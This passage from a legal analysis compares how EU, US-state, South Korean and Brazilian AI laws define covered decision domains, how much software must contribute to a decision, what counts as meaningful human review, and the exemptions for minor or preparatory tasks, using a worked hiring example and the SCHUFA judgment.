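### Colorado's covered domains and prices

Colorado's seven "covered domains" are wider than the EU's entries. Colorado lists "a financial or lending service" where the EU lists creditworthiness, so its law could cover a decision to close a current account. Colorado's insurance domain covers every kind of insurance, including underwriting, pricing, coverage and claims. The housing domain covers the lease or purchase of residential property in Colorado. A decision counts if it relates to the provision of something in these domains, to someone's access to, eligibility for or selection for it, or to compensation.

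Under a separate clause in the Colorado General Assembly's text, different prices or terms make a decision consequential only if they are reasonably likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny access, or to fundamentally alter it. Suppose a model leads a lender to offer two people $12,000 over three years, one at 8 percent interest and the other at 24 percent. The first would pay about $376 a month and the second about $471, or roughly $3,400 more in total. If the second borrower can afford the loan and takes it, the lender can argue that the price did not limit access. If the extra $95 a month makes the loan unaffordable, the clause probably applies.

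Courts usually avoid readings of a law that make one of its clauses almost redundant. The pricing clause would be almost redundant if the general rule already covered interest rates, as a borrower might argue, because setting a rate is part of providing a loan. Colorado's insurance domain itself includes "pricing", so the case for covering an ordinary premium is stronger than the case for covering an ordinary interest rate.

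Even if a loan decision counts as consequential, the borrower receives an explanation only after an "adverse outcome". For prices, that means materially worse terms than "similarly situated consumers" received. The lender will argue that borrowers who got better terms were not similarly situated, because its model gave them different risk scores. If the attorney general accepted that argument, borrowers would be compared only with people who had the same score, and a pricing model that treats equal scores equally could never produce an adverse outcome. The rule works only if someone judges similarity by facts outside the model, such as income and payment history.

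### California's "significant decision"

California's regulations apply to decisions that result in the "provision or denial" of financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or independent contracting, or health care. State officials approved the regulations in September 2025, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*.

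An earlier draft from the agency, quoted in Perkins Coie's *CPPA Signals Significant Revisions Ahead*, also covered insurance and criminal justice (bail bonds, for example), but the final definition includes neither. Alston & Bird noted that the agency also removed decisions that result in "access to" a service. Suppose a letting website's software puts a tenant at the back of the queue for viewings, and the flat is let before her turn comes. That decision arguably relates to her access to housing under Colorado's law, but in California the landlord could argue that nobody denied her housing.

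California's definition covers more workers than Colorado's. It includes independent contractors, so it could apply to self-employed couriers, whom Colorado's employment domain leaves out.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology cover fewer credit decisions than their wording suggests. They implement the California Consumer Privacy Act, which does not apply to personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations* concludes that lending decisions based on such information fall outside the rules. Much of the customer data that lenders hold is subject to that federal law, so many ordinary loan refusals may fall outside the rules even though lending is on the list of covered decisions.

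### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act regulates "high-impact AI". To qualify, a system must operate in a listed area and be capable of significantly affecting or endangering human life, physical safety or basic rights. The areas include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, school assessment and public authorities' decisions about citizens. In policing, the listed use is analysis of biometric data for criminal investigation or arrest.

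One further area in South Korea's Act is much more open-ended. It covers judgments or evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening. A decision to refuse insurance or a tenancy might also qualify, although the Act mentions neither. The government can add more areas by presidential decree, without a new statute.

Brazil's PL 2338 is still a bill, so its list has no legal force and the Chamber of Deputies can change it. Like Annex III, the Senate's text covers education, recruitment, essential services, emergency calls, justice, criminal investigation and border control. It also names self-driving vehicles in public spaces and health applications that assist diagnosis, which the EU handles mainly through product law. Some entries are conditional. A self-driving vehicle, for example, is high-risk only if its use could create a significant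 risk to people's physical safety. Insurance is not listed, so an applicant refused cover would have to show that insurance was an essential service.

### Comparing the lists

| Domain | EU | Colorado | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Recruitment, job advertising and management, including some self-employed work | Employees and applicants; not advertising | Employees and contractors; not advertising | Hiring is a named example |
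| Credit | Individuals' creditworthiness | Any financial or lending service | Financial or lending services, with a large federal exemption | Loan screening is a named example |
| Insurance | Life and health only | All kinds | Not listed | Not named, but may qualify |
| Housing | No general entry | Lease or purchase of a home | Housing | Not named, but may qualify |
| Health care | Public eligibility, emergency triage, some medical devices | Health-care services | Health-care services | Health care and medical devices |
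| Policing | Five entries, plus biometrics | Not listed | Not listed | Biometrics in investigations and arrests |
| Migration | Four entries | Not listed | Not listed | Not named; may qualify as a public decision |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components | Not listed | Not listed | Energy, water, nuclear and transport |
| Elections | Influencing votes | Not listed | Not listed | Not named |

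The largest gap in the US laws is government use of AI against individuals. If police in Denver or Los Angeles used software to predict which residents would commit crimes, neither state's list would cover it. In the EU, such software would be high-risk in cases where the law permits it. The US omission follows from the kind of law each state chose. California's privacy act regulates businesses, so adding policing to its list would not make the act apply to the police. Colorado does cover public benefits, so a consumer-protection statute can extend to some government decisions, but its legislators did not extend it further.

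Insurance and housing are the clearest gaps in the EU's list. A model that makes car insurance unaffordable for a driver is not high-risk, even if the driver needs the car to get to work. Tenant screening has no entry either. A landlord's software that predicts whether someone will pay the rent might count as assessing creditworthiness, but software that predicts complaints from the neighbours would not. The entry on public assistance can, however, cover housing benefits.

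Software that decides who sees a job advertisement can exclude people before they know the job exists. Annex III of the EU AI Act explicitly covers targeted job advertisements. Colorado excludes advertising and marketing from its consequential decisions, and Wyrick Robbins notes that California excludes advertising to consumers. Existing anti-discrimination law may not fill this gap well, because a person who never saw the vacancy is unlikely to complain.

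### Closed lists and open tests

Legislators can define the decisions a law covers by their effect instead of listing domains. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. This test could apply to a refusal of car insurance or a tenancy. It could also apply to a platform's decision to close an account that someone depends on for their livelihood, although that decision belongs to none of the domains in the table.

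The disadvantage of an open test is that nobody can be sure what it covers. The same software may close two people's social-media accounts, ruining a self-employed designer and barely inconveniencing a retired person. This is a serious problem for the AI Act, because a provider must classify its system before selling it, when it knows what the system is for but not whom it will affect. The GDPR's main duties fall on organisations that handle people's data, and an organisation making a decision is better placed to judge its effects. An open test therefore suits duties on deployers better than duties on providers.

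Some US privacy laws combine open-ended wording with a closed list. Colorado's 2021 privacy act uses the phrase "legal or similarly significant effects" but defines it by a list that includes lending, housing, insurance and criminal justice, so the test is closed. Closed lists can also contain open terms, such as "essential" public services in the EU and an employment "opportunity" in Colorado. Companies will still argue about what those words mean, but a seller of tenant-screening software can tell that Colorado's law is relevant to it.

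A missing entry matters less when a regulator can add it without new legislation. Colorado's attorney general can clarify terms, but adding a domain requires a new statute. California's agency can amend its own regulations. In the EU, the Commission can add uses to Annex III unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. Car insurance and tenant screening might pass the Article 7 test for additions, since essential private services already belong to one of Annex III's eight areas. Software that closes social-media accounts fits none of those areas, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add it.

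## How much the software must contribute to the decision

Software that meets a law's definition and serves a listed use, such as hiring, may still fall outside the law if it contributes too little to the decision. The narrowest version of this contribution test, in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires the software to make the decision alone. The broadest, in Colorado's repealed 2024 act, required only that the software's output helped with the decision and could have changed it. The EU AI Act has no general contribution test, so software meant for ranking job applicants is high-risk even if a person makes every decision.

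Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for five identical jobs. Software scores and ranks all 400, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and hires five. The recruiter makes a real choice among those 20, but nobody reads the other 380 applications. Whether a law applies can depend on which group an applicant is in.

### The wording of the tests

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, these words exclude any decision in which a person takes part. Under guidelines that EU data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, however, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 22 generally prohibits the decisions it covers, whereas the US tests mostly lead to notices, explanations or audits. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for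 a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

California's privacy regulations cover automated decision-making technology (ADMT) used to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). The regulations define "substantially replace" as using an output to make a decision "without human involvement", so the phrase is closer to "solely" than it sounds. Unlike Article 22, they also define human involvement, for which the law firm Kegler Brown lists three conditions: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision. If any condition is missing, the decision counts as made without human involvement.

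An earlier version would have applied to many more employers. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision, meaning its output was "a key factor". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Report Supplement* (2024) quotes an example from that year's drafts in which a human reviewer uses a score as a primary factor. The agency dropped this wording in 2025 to focus on a higher-risk use, simplify compliance and come closer to other jurisdictions' rules, as it explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. It may revisit the definition later.

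New York City's Local Law 144 applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretionary decision-making, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. Almost any useful hiring tool could substantially assist a recruiter. However, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the phrase to three cases:

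- the employer relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output
- the output is one of several criteria and has more weight than any other
- the output overrules conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment

Virginia's vetoed HB 2094 would have covered systems specifically intended to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a "substantial factor" in making one. It defined "substantial factor" as the "principal basis" for the decision, so the bill was closer to New York City's rule than to Colorado's 2024 act, which also used the term "substantial factor". A year earlier, Virginia legislators had considered HB 747, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes as requiring a "controlling factor". That bill did not define the term.

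Colorado's 2026 statute requires the software to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must both be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than trivial) in the decision and affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people, limiting the options or recommending one. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

Colorado's 2024 definition of "substantial factor" was broader. It covered any factor that came from an AI system, assisted in making a consequential decision and was capable of altering the outcome. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) identifies the main difference as the new text's requirement that the output actually affect the outcome, rather than merely be capable of doing so. Suppose the recruiter has a score on the screen for every applicant but would have hired the same five people without it. The score met the 2024 test if it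 assisted the recruiter, because it could have altered the result. Under the 2026 test, the employer can argue that the score did not affect who was hired.

The wording of the second condition weakens that argument. It starts with effects on "the outcome", but its examples end with altering *how* a decision is made. A ranking that changes the order in which a recruiter reads applications alters how the decision is made, even if the same people get the jobs. The attorney general's rules could settle which part of the condition controls.

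An effect test is also harder to apply in advance. A vendor can tell from a program's design whether its output could change a decision, but nobody can observe an actual effect until the decision has been made. Colorado employers must notify applicants before using the software to influence a decision, so a cautious employer will give notice whenever an effect is likely. In practice, this brings the 2026 test closer to the old capability test.

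### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to more decisions than its wording suggests because of a credit case. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her her score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the loan decisions. Hesse's data-protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

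In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union divided Article 22 of the GDPR into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges thought the concept broad enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability. The score met the second condition because software alone produced it. On the third, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The score therefore counted as a decision in its own right, at least where a lender "draws strongly" on it.

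The judges also argued that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank made a decision. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The bank might have to give it, but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Two companies could thus avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

This reasoning changes where the contribution test applies. If the bank's refusal is the decision, a bank employee's involvement may take it outside Article 22. But if the score is the decision, no employee helps make it, and what matters is how strongly the bank relies on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that the involvement of bank staff made no difference because they followed the scores in almost all cases.

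The judgment leaves employers uncertain how much reliance on a score is enough for Article 22 to apply. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the classification of the score rested on a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. The judges gave no percentage, so a lender that refuses 70 percent of people with low scores cannot tell whether it relies "strongly" on the scores. The finding concerned only low scores, so the agency's scoring can come under Article 22 even if a good score does not guarantee a loan.

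The other uncertainty is whether the reasoning applies to software that an employer runs itself. The judges referred expressly to a situation with three parties: the person, the agency and the bank. An employer that runs its own ranking software makes the decision and has access to the information about it, so the gap in protection that worried the judges is smaller. But their broad reading of "decision" does not depend on that gap, and a national court could apply it to a ranking. The argument is strongest where an outside company calculates scores for many employers, as SCHUFA does for banks.

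SCHUFA did not automatically lose the right to calculate scores, because the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law validly authorised the practice. The court seriously doubted that it did.

### Why the EU AI Act starts from the intended purpose

The recruitment entry in the AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems intended to filter applications or evaluate candidates, even if they do not decide anything alone. Other entries expressly cover software that only assists, such as a system that helps a judge research the law. The Act exempts some systems that do minor tasks, but not software that profiles people, which includes software that ranks job applicants.

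One reason is that a provider cannot know before a sale how closely each customer's recruiters will check the results. One customer may read all 400 applications and another only 20. If human involvement determined the risk class, the same product would be high-risk only for the second customer, and the provider could not know whether to build in the required safeguards.

The EU AI Act's safeguards for high-risk systems also include human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand, oversee and override them. It mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If having a human reviewer took a system out of the high-risk class, these duties would no longer apply in the cases where reviewers most need support.

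The AI Act is over-inclusive in a way that the US tests try to avoid. A ranking program remains high-risk even if a recruiter barely glances at its results before reading every application. The provider must still meet all the duties for high-risk systems, even though that company's use of the program has almost no effect on anyone. The system's contribution can also matter under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. An employer could argue that it owes no explanation if the recruiter did not base the decision on the ranking.

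### One vacancy under every test

In the original version of the example, the ranking determines which applications the recruiter reads. The New York City rule probably fits best, because the employer relies solely on a ranking for the 380 people whose applications nobody reads. The rule includes a similar example, in which an employer needs a bias audit for software that screens résumés even though the software does not make the final choice. Colorado's 2026 test should also apply. ZwillGen considers systems that filter candidates out of further human review almost certainly in scope.

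Under the GDPR and California's regulations, the employer would probably argue that a person chose the five hires and decided to read only 20 applications. But choosing a cut-off is different from considering a particular applicant. The recruiter knew at most a number about the person ranked 250th. The California Privacy Protection Agency took a similar view in its *FSOR Appendix B*, after a commenter asked it to exclude software that recruiters use to narrow a pool by search terms. The agency refused, replying that the rules would apply if a business used such software to make a significant decision without human involvement.

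The recruiter read the other 15 applications before rejecting them, so those rejections fall outside the GDPR and probably outside California's rules. In Colorado, the employer could argue that the ranking only helped these applicants, because it got their applications read. Sending all 395 rejected applicants the same explanation would be simpler.

Suppose the recruiter still sees the ranking but now reads all 400 applications before hiring five people. California's rules no longer apply if this review meets the three conditions, and Article 22 probably doesn't either. In New York City, the answer depends on whether the recruiter gives the ranking more weight than any other criterion, which the recruiter may not know. In Colorado, the employer could make the argument about independent review that ZwillGen describes. The state's 2024 act would still have applied, because the ranking assists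 the recruiter and could alter the choice.

**The score is one of six marks.** Suppose instead that the recruiter reads each application, marks it out of 10 on each of five criteria, such as experience and references, and adds the software's score as a sixth mark. The five people with the highest totals get the jobs. The New York City rule does not apply, because the six marks have equal weight and the software's score does not outweigh any other criterion. The rule would apply if the employer raised the software's share to 17 percent and gave each other mark 16.6 percent. With only two criteria, however, the rule would not apply even if the software's score had a 49 percent share, because the other criterion would have 51 percent.

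Formal weights can also hide how much a score matters. Suppose the recruiter gives nearly everyone a 7 or an 8, so each of the five human marks has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the software's scores have a standard deviation of 3. If the marks are independent of one another, the software's share of the variance in the totals is:

3² / (3² + 5 × 0.5²) = 9 / 10.25 ≈ 88 percent

The software supplies one-sixth of the marks but largely determines who gets the jobs. Colorado's 2026 test handles this case better than New York City's because it depends on the effect of the score. An investigator could check that effect by adding up the marks without the score and seeing whether the same five people still ranked highest.

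California's text counts a reviewer as human involvement only if they analyse the software's output, and a recruiter who merely adds it to a total has not done so. But a regulator would struggle to describe a decision as made "without human involvement" when the recruiter had read every application and given five of the six marks.

**The recruiter may override the software but never does.** Suppose finally that the software selects five people in each round of hiring and the recruiter can replace any of them, but has never done so in 20 rounds and 100 selections. The software meets Colorado's test because its recommendation settles the outcome. It probably meets New York City's test too, because the employer seems to consider nothing else. Article 22 probably applies because token human involvement doesn't count and the pattern resembles the banks' reliance on SCHUFA scores.

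A record without overrides does not prove that nobody reviewed the selections. If a careful recruiter would replace one selection in 20, the chance of no replacements in 100 selections is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 percent. If the software is so good that a careful recruiter would replace only one in 200, the chance is about 61 percent. California's agency would therefore need other evidence, such as whether the recruiter opened the applications and how long the recruiter spent on each one.

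The table applies each test as if the employer and its software met the law's other conditions. "Probably" and "doubtful" mark results that a court or regulator could reasonably decide differently.

| Test | Reads only the top 20 | Reads all 400 | Score is one of six equal marks | May override but never does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably applies to the 380 | Probably not | Probably not | Probably applies |
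| California | Probably applies to the 380 | No, if the review is genuine | Probably not | Doubtful |
| New York City | Applies | Doubtful | No | Probably applies |
| Virginia HB 2094 (vetoed) | Probably would have applied | Probably not | No | Probably would have applied |
| Colorado 2026 | Applies | Doubtful | Probably applies | Applies |
| Colorado 2024 (repealed) | Would have applied | Would have applied | Would have applied | Would have applied |
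| EU AI Act | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |

### What counts as meaningful review

California and Colorado both define proper human review, but they use it for different purposes. In California, such review before a decision takes the software outside the rules. In Colorado, a person can request review as a remedy after an adverse outcome, but this does not change whether the statute applied.

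| Requirement | California: human involvement | Colorado: meaningful human review |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Has training, and can understand the output's intended use, limitations, kinds of input and principal factors |
| Evidence | Analyses the output and other relevant information | Considers relevant, available primary evidence |
| Authority | Can make or change the decision | Can approve, modify or override the decision |
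| Independence | No separate requirement | Must not default to the output |
| When | Before the decision | After an adverse outcome, on request and if commercially reasonable |

Colorado's definition is stricter. "Primary evidence" should mean the application itself, not just the software's summary of it. The ban on defaulting to the output also covers a reviewer who reads the file but always agrees with the software. However, the right to human review depends on what is "commercially reasonable", while the 2024 act required an appeal with human review wherever it was technically feasible. ZwillGen expects the new standard to let companies limit reviews where they make too many decisions to consider each one individually, and those may be the companies whose original decisions received the least human attention.

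Businesses and critics of the narrower rules both objected to California's definition. Some businesses found "relevant" information too vague and proposed "necessary" instead. They also wanted the definition to require only that a reviewer be equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, not that the reviewer check every result. The critics feared that even "glancing involvement" by a reviewer would let a company avoid the rules. One group asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority.

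The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected all these changes. It said that a reviewer need not examine "all" information, but that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. It called the definition a "performance-based standard" and denied that companies could exempt themselves from the rules by self-certifying. The agency is right about the law, but in practice a company that breaks the rules by wrongly concluding that its reviewers are sufficiently involved will not have sent the notices that would alert applicants to the software.

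### What employers gain by changing the process

The National Law Review describes California's definition as a "human involvement" exception that lets companies avoid burdensome compliance work. In the example, the employer could qualify by having someone review the remaining 380 applications, which would take 19 hours at three minutes each or just over two hours at 20 seconds each. An employer would claim the exception with either review. The faster one is much cheaper but gives applicants very little protection, while the slower one gives them a real safeguard.

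Employers can also respond to the New York City rule by adding criteria or adjusting weights until the software's score no longer counts the most. Critics told California's agency that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to get around the city's law. Virginia's "principal basis" standard would have created a similar incentive, because an employer could have named something else, such as the interview, as the main basis for its decisions.

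Under Colorado's 2026 statute, adding a human reviewer helps an employer avoid the law's duties only if the review reduces the software's influence on the decision. An employer can also avoid those duties by removing scores and rankings and keeping only neutral summaries, which reduces the software's influence in a way outsiders can check. But the statute gives employers little reason to measure that influence, because finding that a score changes outcomes would show that the duties apply to them.

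Employers have far less to gain from rearranging the process under Colorado's 2024 test and the EU AI Act. Careful review also does not affect whether either law applies. An employer whose recruiters read every application is in the same class as one that rejects people automatically, though the first will probably find some of the duties easier to meet.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

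A human-review exemption makes sense only if reviewers catch a reasonable share of the software's mistakes. Experiments on hiring suggest that they often don't.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose among candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Participants selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or when the recommendations showed no racial preference. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. Their choices sometimes shifted even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. The participants were not making real hires, so the exact figure may not apply to a company's recruiters. But they all had the information and authority to disagree, which is most of what California's definition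 requires.

Even experienced professionals may rely too heavily on software when they review its advice. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI advice they received. Recruiters with better AI made less accurate assessments than those with worse AI. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. The more experienced recruiters accounted for these effects. A law that exempts decisions reviewed by a person may therefore work worst when the software is usually right, because reviewers then have the least reason to watch for its remaining errors.

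Overriding software more often does not always lead to better decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. The study was not an experiment on the managers' decisions, and length of employment is only one measure of a good hire and does not measure fairness between groups. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high override rate as proof of good review, just as a rate of zero does not prove that review is absent.

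Human review protects applicants only if reviewers override the software's output when it is wrong. An employer could test this by mixing deliberately incorrect rankings into a reviewer's practice files and counting how many the reviewer corrects. If a recruiter catches two errors out of 20, the employer has little basis for claiming that the review protects applicants, however much authority the recruiter has. None of the contribution tests requires such a measurement. California's comes closest, since the agency calls it performance-based, but its three conditions cover what reviewers know, do and may decide, not how often they are right.

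## Exceptions for minor and preparatory tasks

Some software for a listed use does only minor tasks, such as scanning application forms. Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts some of this software under what the European Commission calls the "filter mechanism". Colorado's 2026 statute also excludes minor tasks, along with activities that can seriously affect people, such as fraud prevention. Under both laws, the company initially decides whether an exception applies.

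### The steps of the EU filter

Only systems on the Annex III list can use the filter. AI that is high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product, such as a medical device, stays high-risk however small its task. According to the text of Article 6 on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a listed system leaves the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The provider has to show that the system is intended to do one of four things:

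- (a) perform a narrow procedural task
- (b) improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- (d) perform a preparatory task for an assessment in a listed use

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions.

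Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which are not binding, a provider whose system meets one of the four conditions does not also have to prove that the risk is low, and the exemption holds even if some risk remains. But the Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also wants providers to read them in light of the Act's words about material influence. Under Recital 53 of the Act, a system avoids material influence only if it has no impact on the substance of the decision. Colorado's test is less strict, because it also disregards trivial influence.

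A consulate might use software to scan visa applications, convert them to text, file each document in a fixed folder such as "travel itinerary" and mark exact duplicates. The Commission says such a system could qualify as a narrow procedural task. It could not qualify if it also labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", hid some of them, suggested next steps or assessed the applicant's credibility.

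Sorting a document into the right folder depends only on its type, while calling it "useful" is a judgment about the decision the official has yet to make. An official who is short of time may never open a letter marked "less useful", even if it is the applicant's best evidence.

The Commission gives similar pairs of examples for the other conditions.

| Condition | Can pass | Does not pass |
|---|---|---|
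| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the year group applied for | Scoring or ranking the material that a person will assess |
| Improving a completed activity | Linking the conclusions of a finished decision to the evidence for them | Checking a person's decision and producing a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
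| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines | Recommending a result in a particular case |

*EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, highlights two employment tools that can also qualify for an exception: software that writes a job description from a recruiter's inputs, and software that only organises attendance data into reports.

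### Hard cases under the four conditions

The Commission reads the second condition narrowly. It contrasts "improve" with "review" and says that an improvement should not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. Yet it also accepts software that flags errors in finished work. Suppose an official miscalculates a family's income and awards €310 a month instead of €380. If software points out the mistake and the official corrects it, the family gains €70 a month, which changes its economic position. Presumably the software still qualifies for the exception because the official made the correction. Under a strict reading, though, it could flag only errors whose correction would not change anyone's rights or position.

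The third condition allows software a larger role, because comparing a completed decision with past ones may lead a person to change it. The Act's example is software that finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The teacher must have finished grading first, and the software may only compare the grades with earlier ones. Whoever reviews a discrepancy must go back to the evidence behind the original grade, so the Commission wants the software to give information about each discrepancy as well as flag it.

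Search tools are hard to classify under the fourth condition. Recital 53 lists searching, indexing and linking as preparatory tasks. But most search engines put the most relevant results first, and the Commission says that ranking input data goes beyond a narrow procedural task. If a visa official searches a file for "employer" and gets ten documents in order of relevance, the software has ranked the evidence. The provider's best argument is that the official chose the query and can open all ten. That argument is weaker if the software chooses the query and shows only three results.

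A provider cannot pass the filter just by requiring a person to check the output. Human involvement matters only as evidence of what the software does, for example that an official does the whole assessment and the software only prepares the papers.

### The bar on profiling

Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Software that copies the employment dates from a CV into a table processes personal data but does not evaluate anyone. If it infers from gaps between those dates that an applicant is unreliable, it is profiling the applicant and the exception does not apply.

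The Commission considers that sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgment. In its view, a customs system that uses a shipment's route, container number and payment method to estimate whether the shipment breaks import rules is not profiling either, because it assesses goods. Profiling can make a system high-risk even if the person profiled is not the person affected by the decision. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool might otherwise meet the third condition, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

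This bar is a strong safeguard in hiring and credit, where the most influential software evaluates people. It is a much weaker safeguard elsewhere on the list, because software that helps a judge research the law or controls the pressure in a gas network may not evaluate anyone. Whether such systems are exempt depends on how strictly authorities read the four conditions.

### Systems split into minor parts

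A company could try to qualify for the exceptions by splitting one product into several that each do a smaller task. Suppose a hiring product has one module that extracts qualifications from CVs, a second that compares them with the job requirements, and a third that arranges the applicants for the recruiter. The company could call the first procedural and the second preparatory, and say that the third only controls a display.

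The Commission would classify the three modules as one system. If their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person in a listed use, the whole system is high-risk, even if one module would qualify for an exception on its own. The same rule applies to AI agents that act together for a high-risk purpose.

A procedural part can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. CV-extraction software may therefore be exempt if a recruiter reads its table, but not if the table goes straight into a ranking module. This distinction makes sense because a recruiter might notice an extraction error, while in a ranking module the error could lower a candidate's rank without anyone noticing. The distinction is awkward for a company that sells only the extraction software and does not know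 what its customers will connect it to. The draft rule refers to how components are "configured as intended to be used", which suggests that the company assembling the product should be responsible for the combination.

### Self-assessment and registration

A provider can use an exemption without an authority's prior approval, but before selling the system or putting it into service, it must write an assessment. The assessment must describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. Authorities can ask to see this document. The main high-risk duties do not apply to the provider or deployer of an exempt system.

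The provider must also register the exempted system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. A document published by the Council of the EU presents the change as a lighter burden for providers whose systems do only "narrow or procedural tasks".

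The European Data Protection Board, made up of data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the proposal in a joint opinion. They warned that it would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim exemptions wrongly to avoid public scrutiny (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They also thought deployers would find it harder to check what they were buying, as Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. In February 2026, 60 civil-society organisations, public authorities and individuals asked legislators to reject the proposal. They argued in a statement, EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), that companies would gain almost nothing from it.

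Providers that rely on an exemption must still register their systems, but they now submit less information. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but deletes two of the items required from these providers. The original wording, in Statewatch's *Annex II*, required a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the member states where the system is available. Under the amended list in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, providers still submit their contact details, the system's name and status, its intended purpose and the condition they rely on for the exemption.

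An entry for hiring software could therefore give the purpose as "organising job applications" and the condition as "preparatory task". A reader cannot tell whether "organising" means filing applications by date or putting the best ones first. An authority can request the full assessment, but a rejected applicant or a journalist has no such right under Article 6. An authority in Portugal also cannot tell from the entry whether the system is on sale there. Removing the summary saves providers very little work, since they still have to write the assessment it would have summarised.

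The missing summaries may also make the filter harder to improve, because thousands of short explanations from providers would have been an obvious source of evidence for changing its conditions. The Commission can add or modify conditions if it has concrete and reliable evidence that Annex III covers systems without significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

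### Colorado's exclusions for minor tasks

The Colorado General Assembly excluded many activities from the definition of a consequential decision. Four of the exclusions cover minor work: low-stakes or routine processes, summaries for human review, narrow procedural tasks, and routine academic administration. All four use the phrase "materially influence", which is already the statute's main test.

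The exclusions for procedural tasks and academic administration have almost no effect because they repeat a condition already in the law. They exclude only software that does not materially influence a decision, which the law already did not cover. A university that uses software to assign students to seminar groups gains no certainty from the academic exclusion, because its lawyers must still determine whether the software materially influences a decision.

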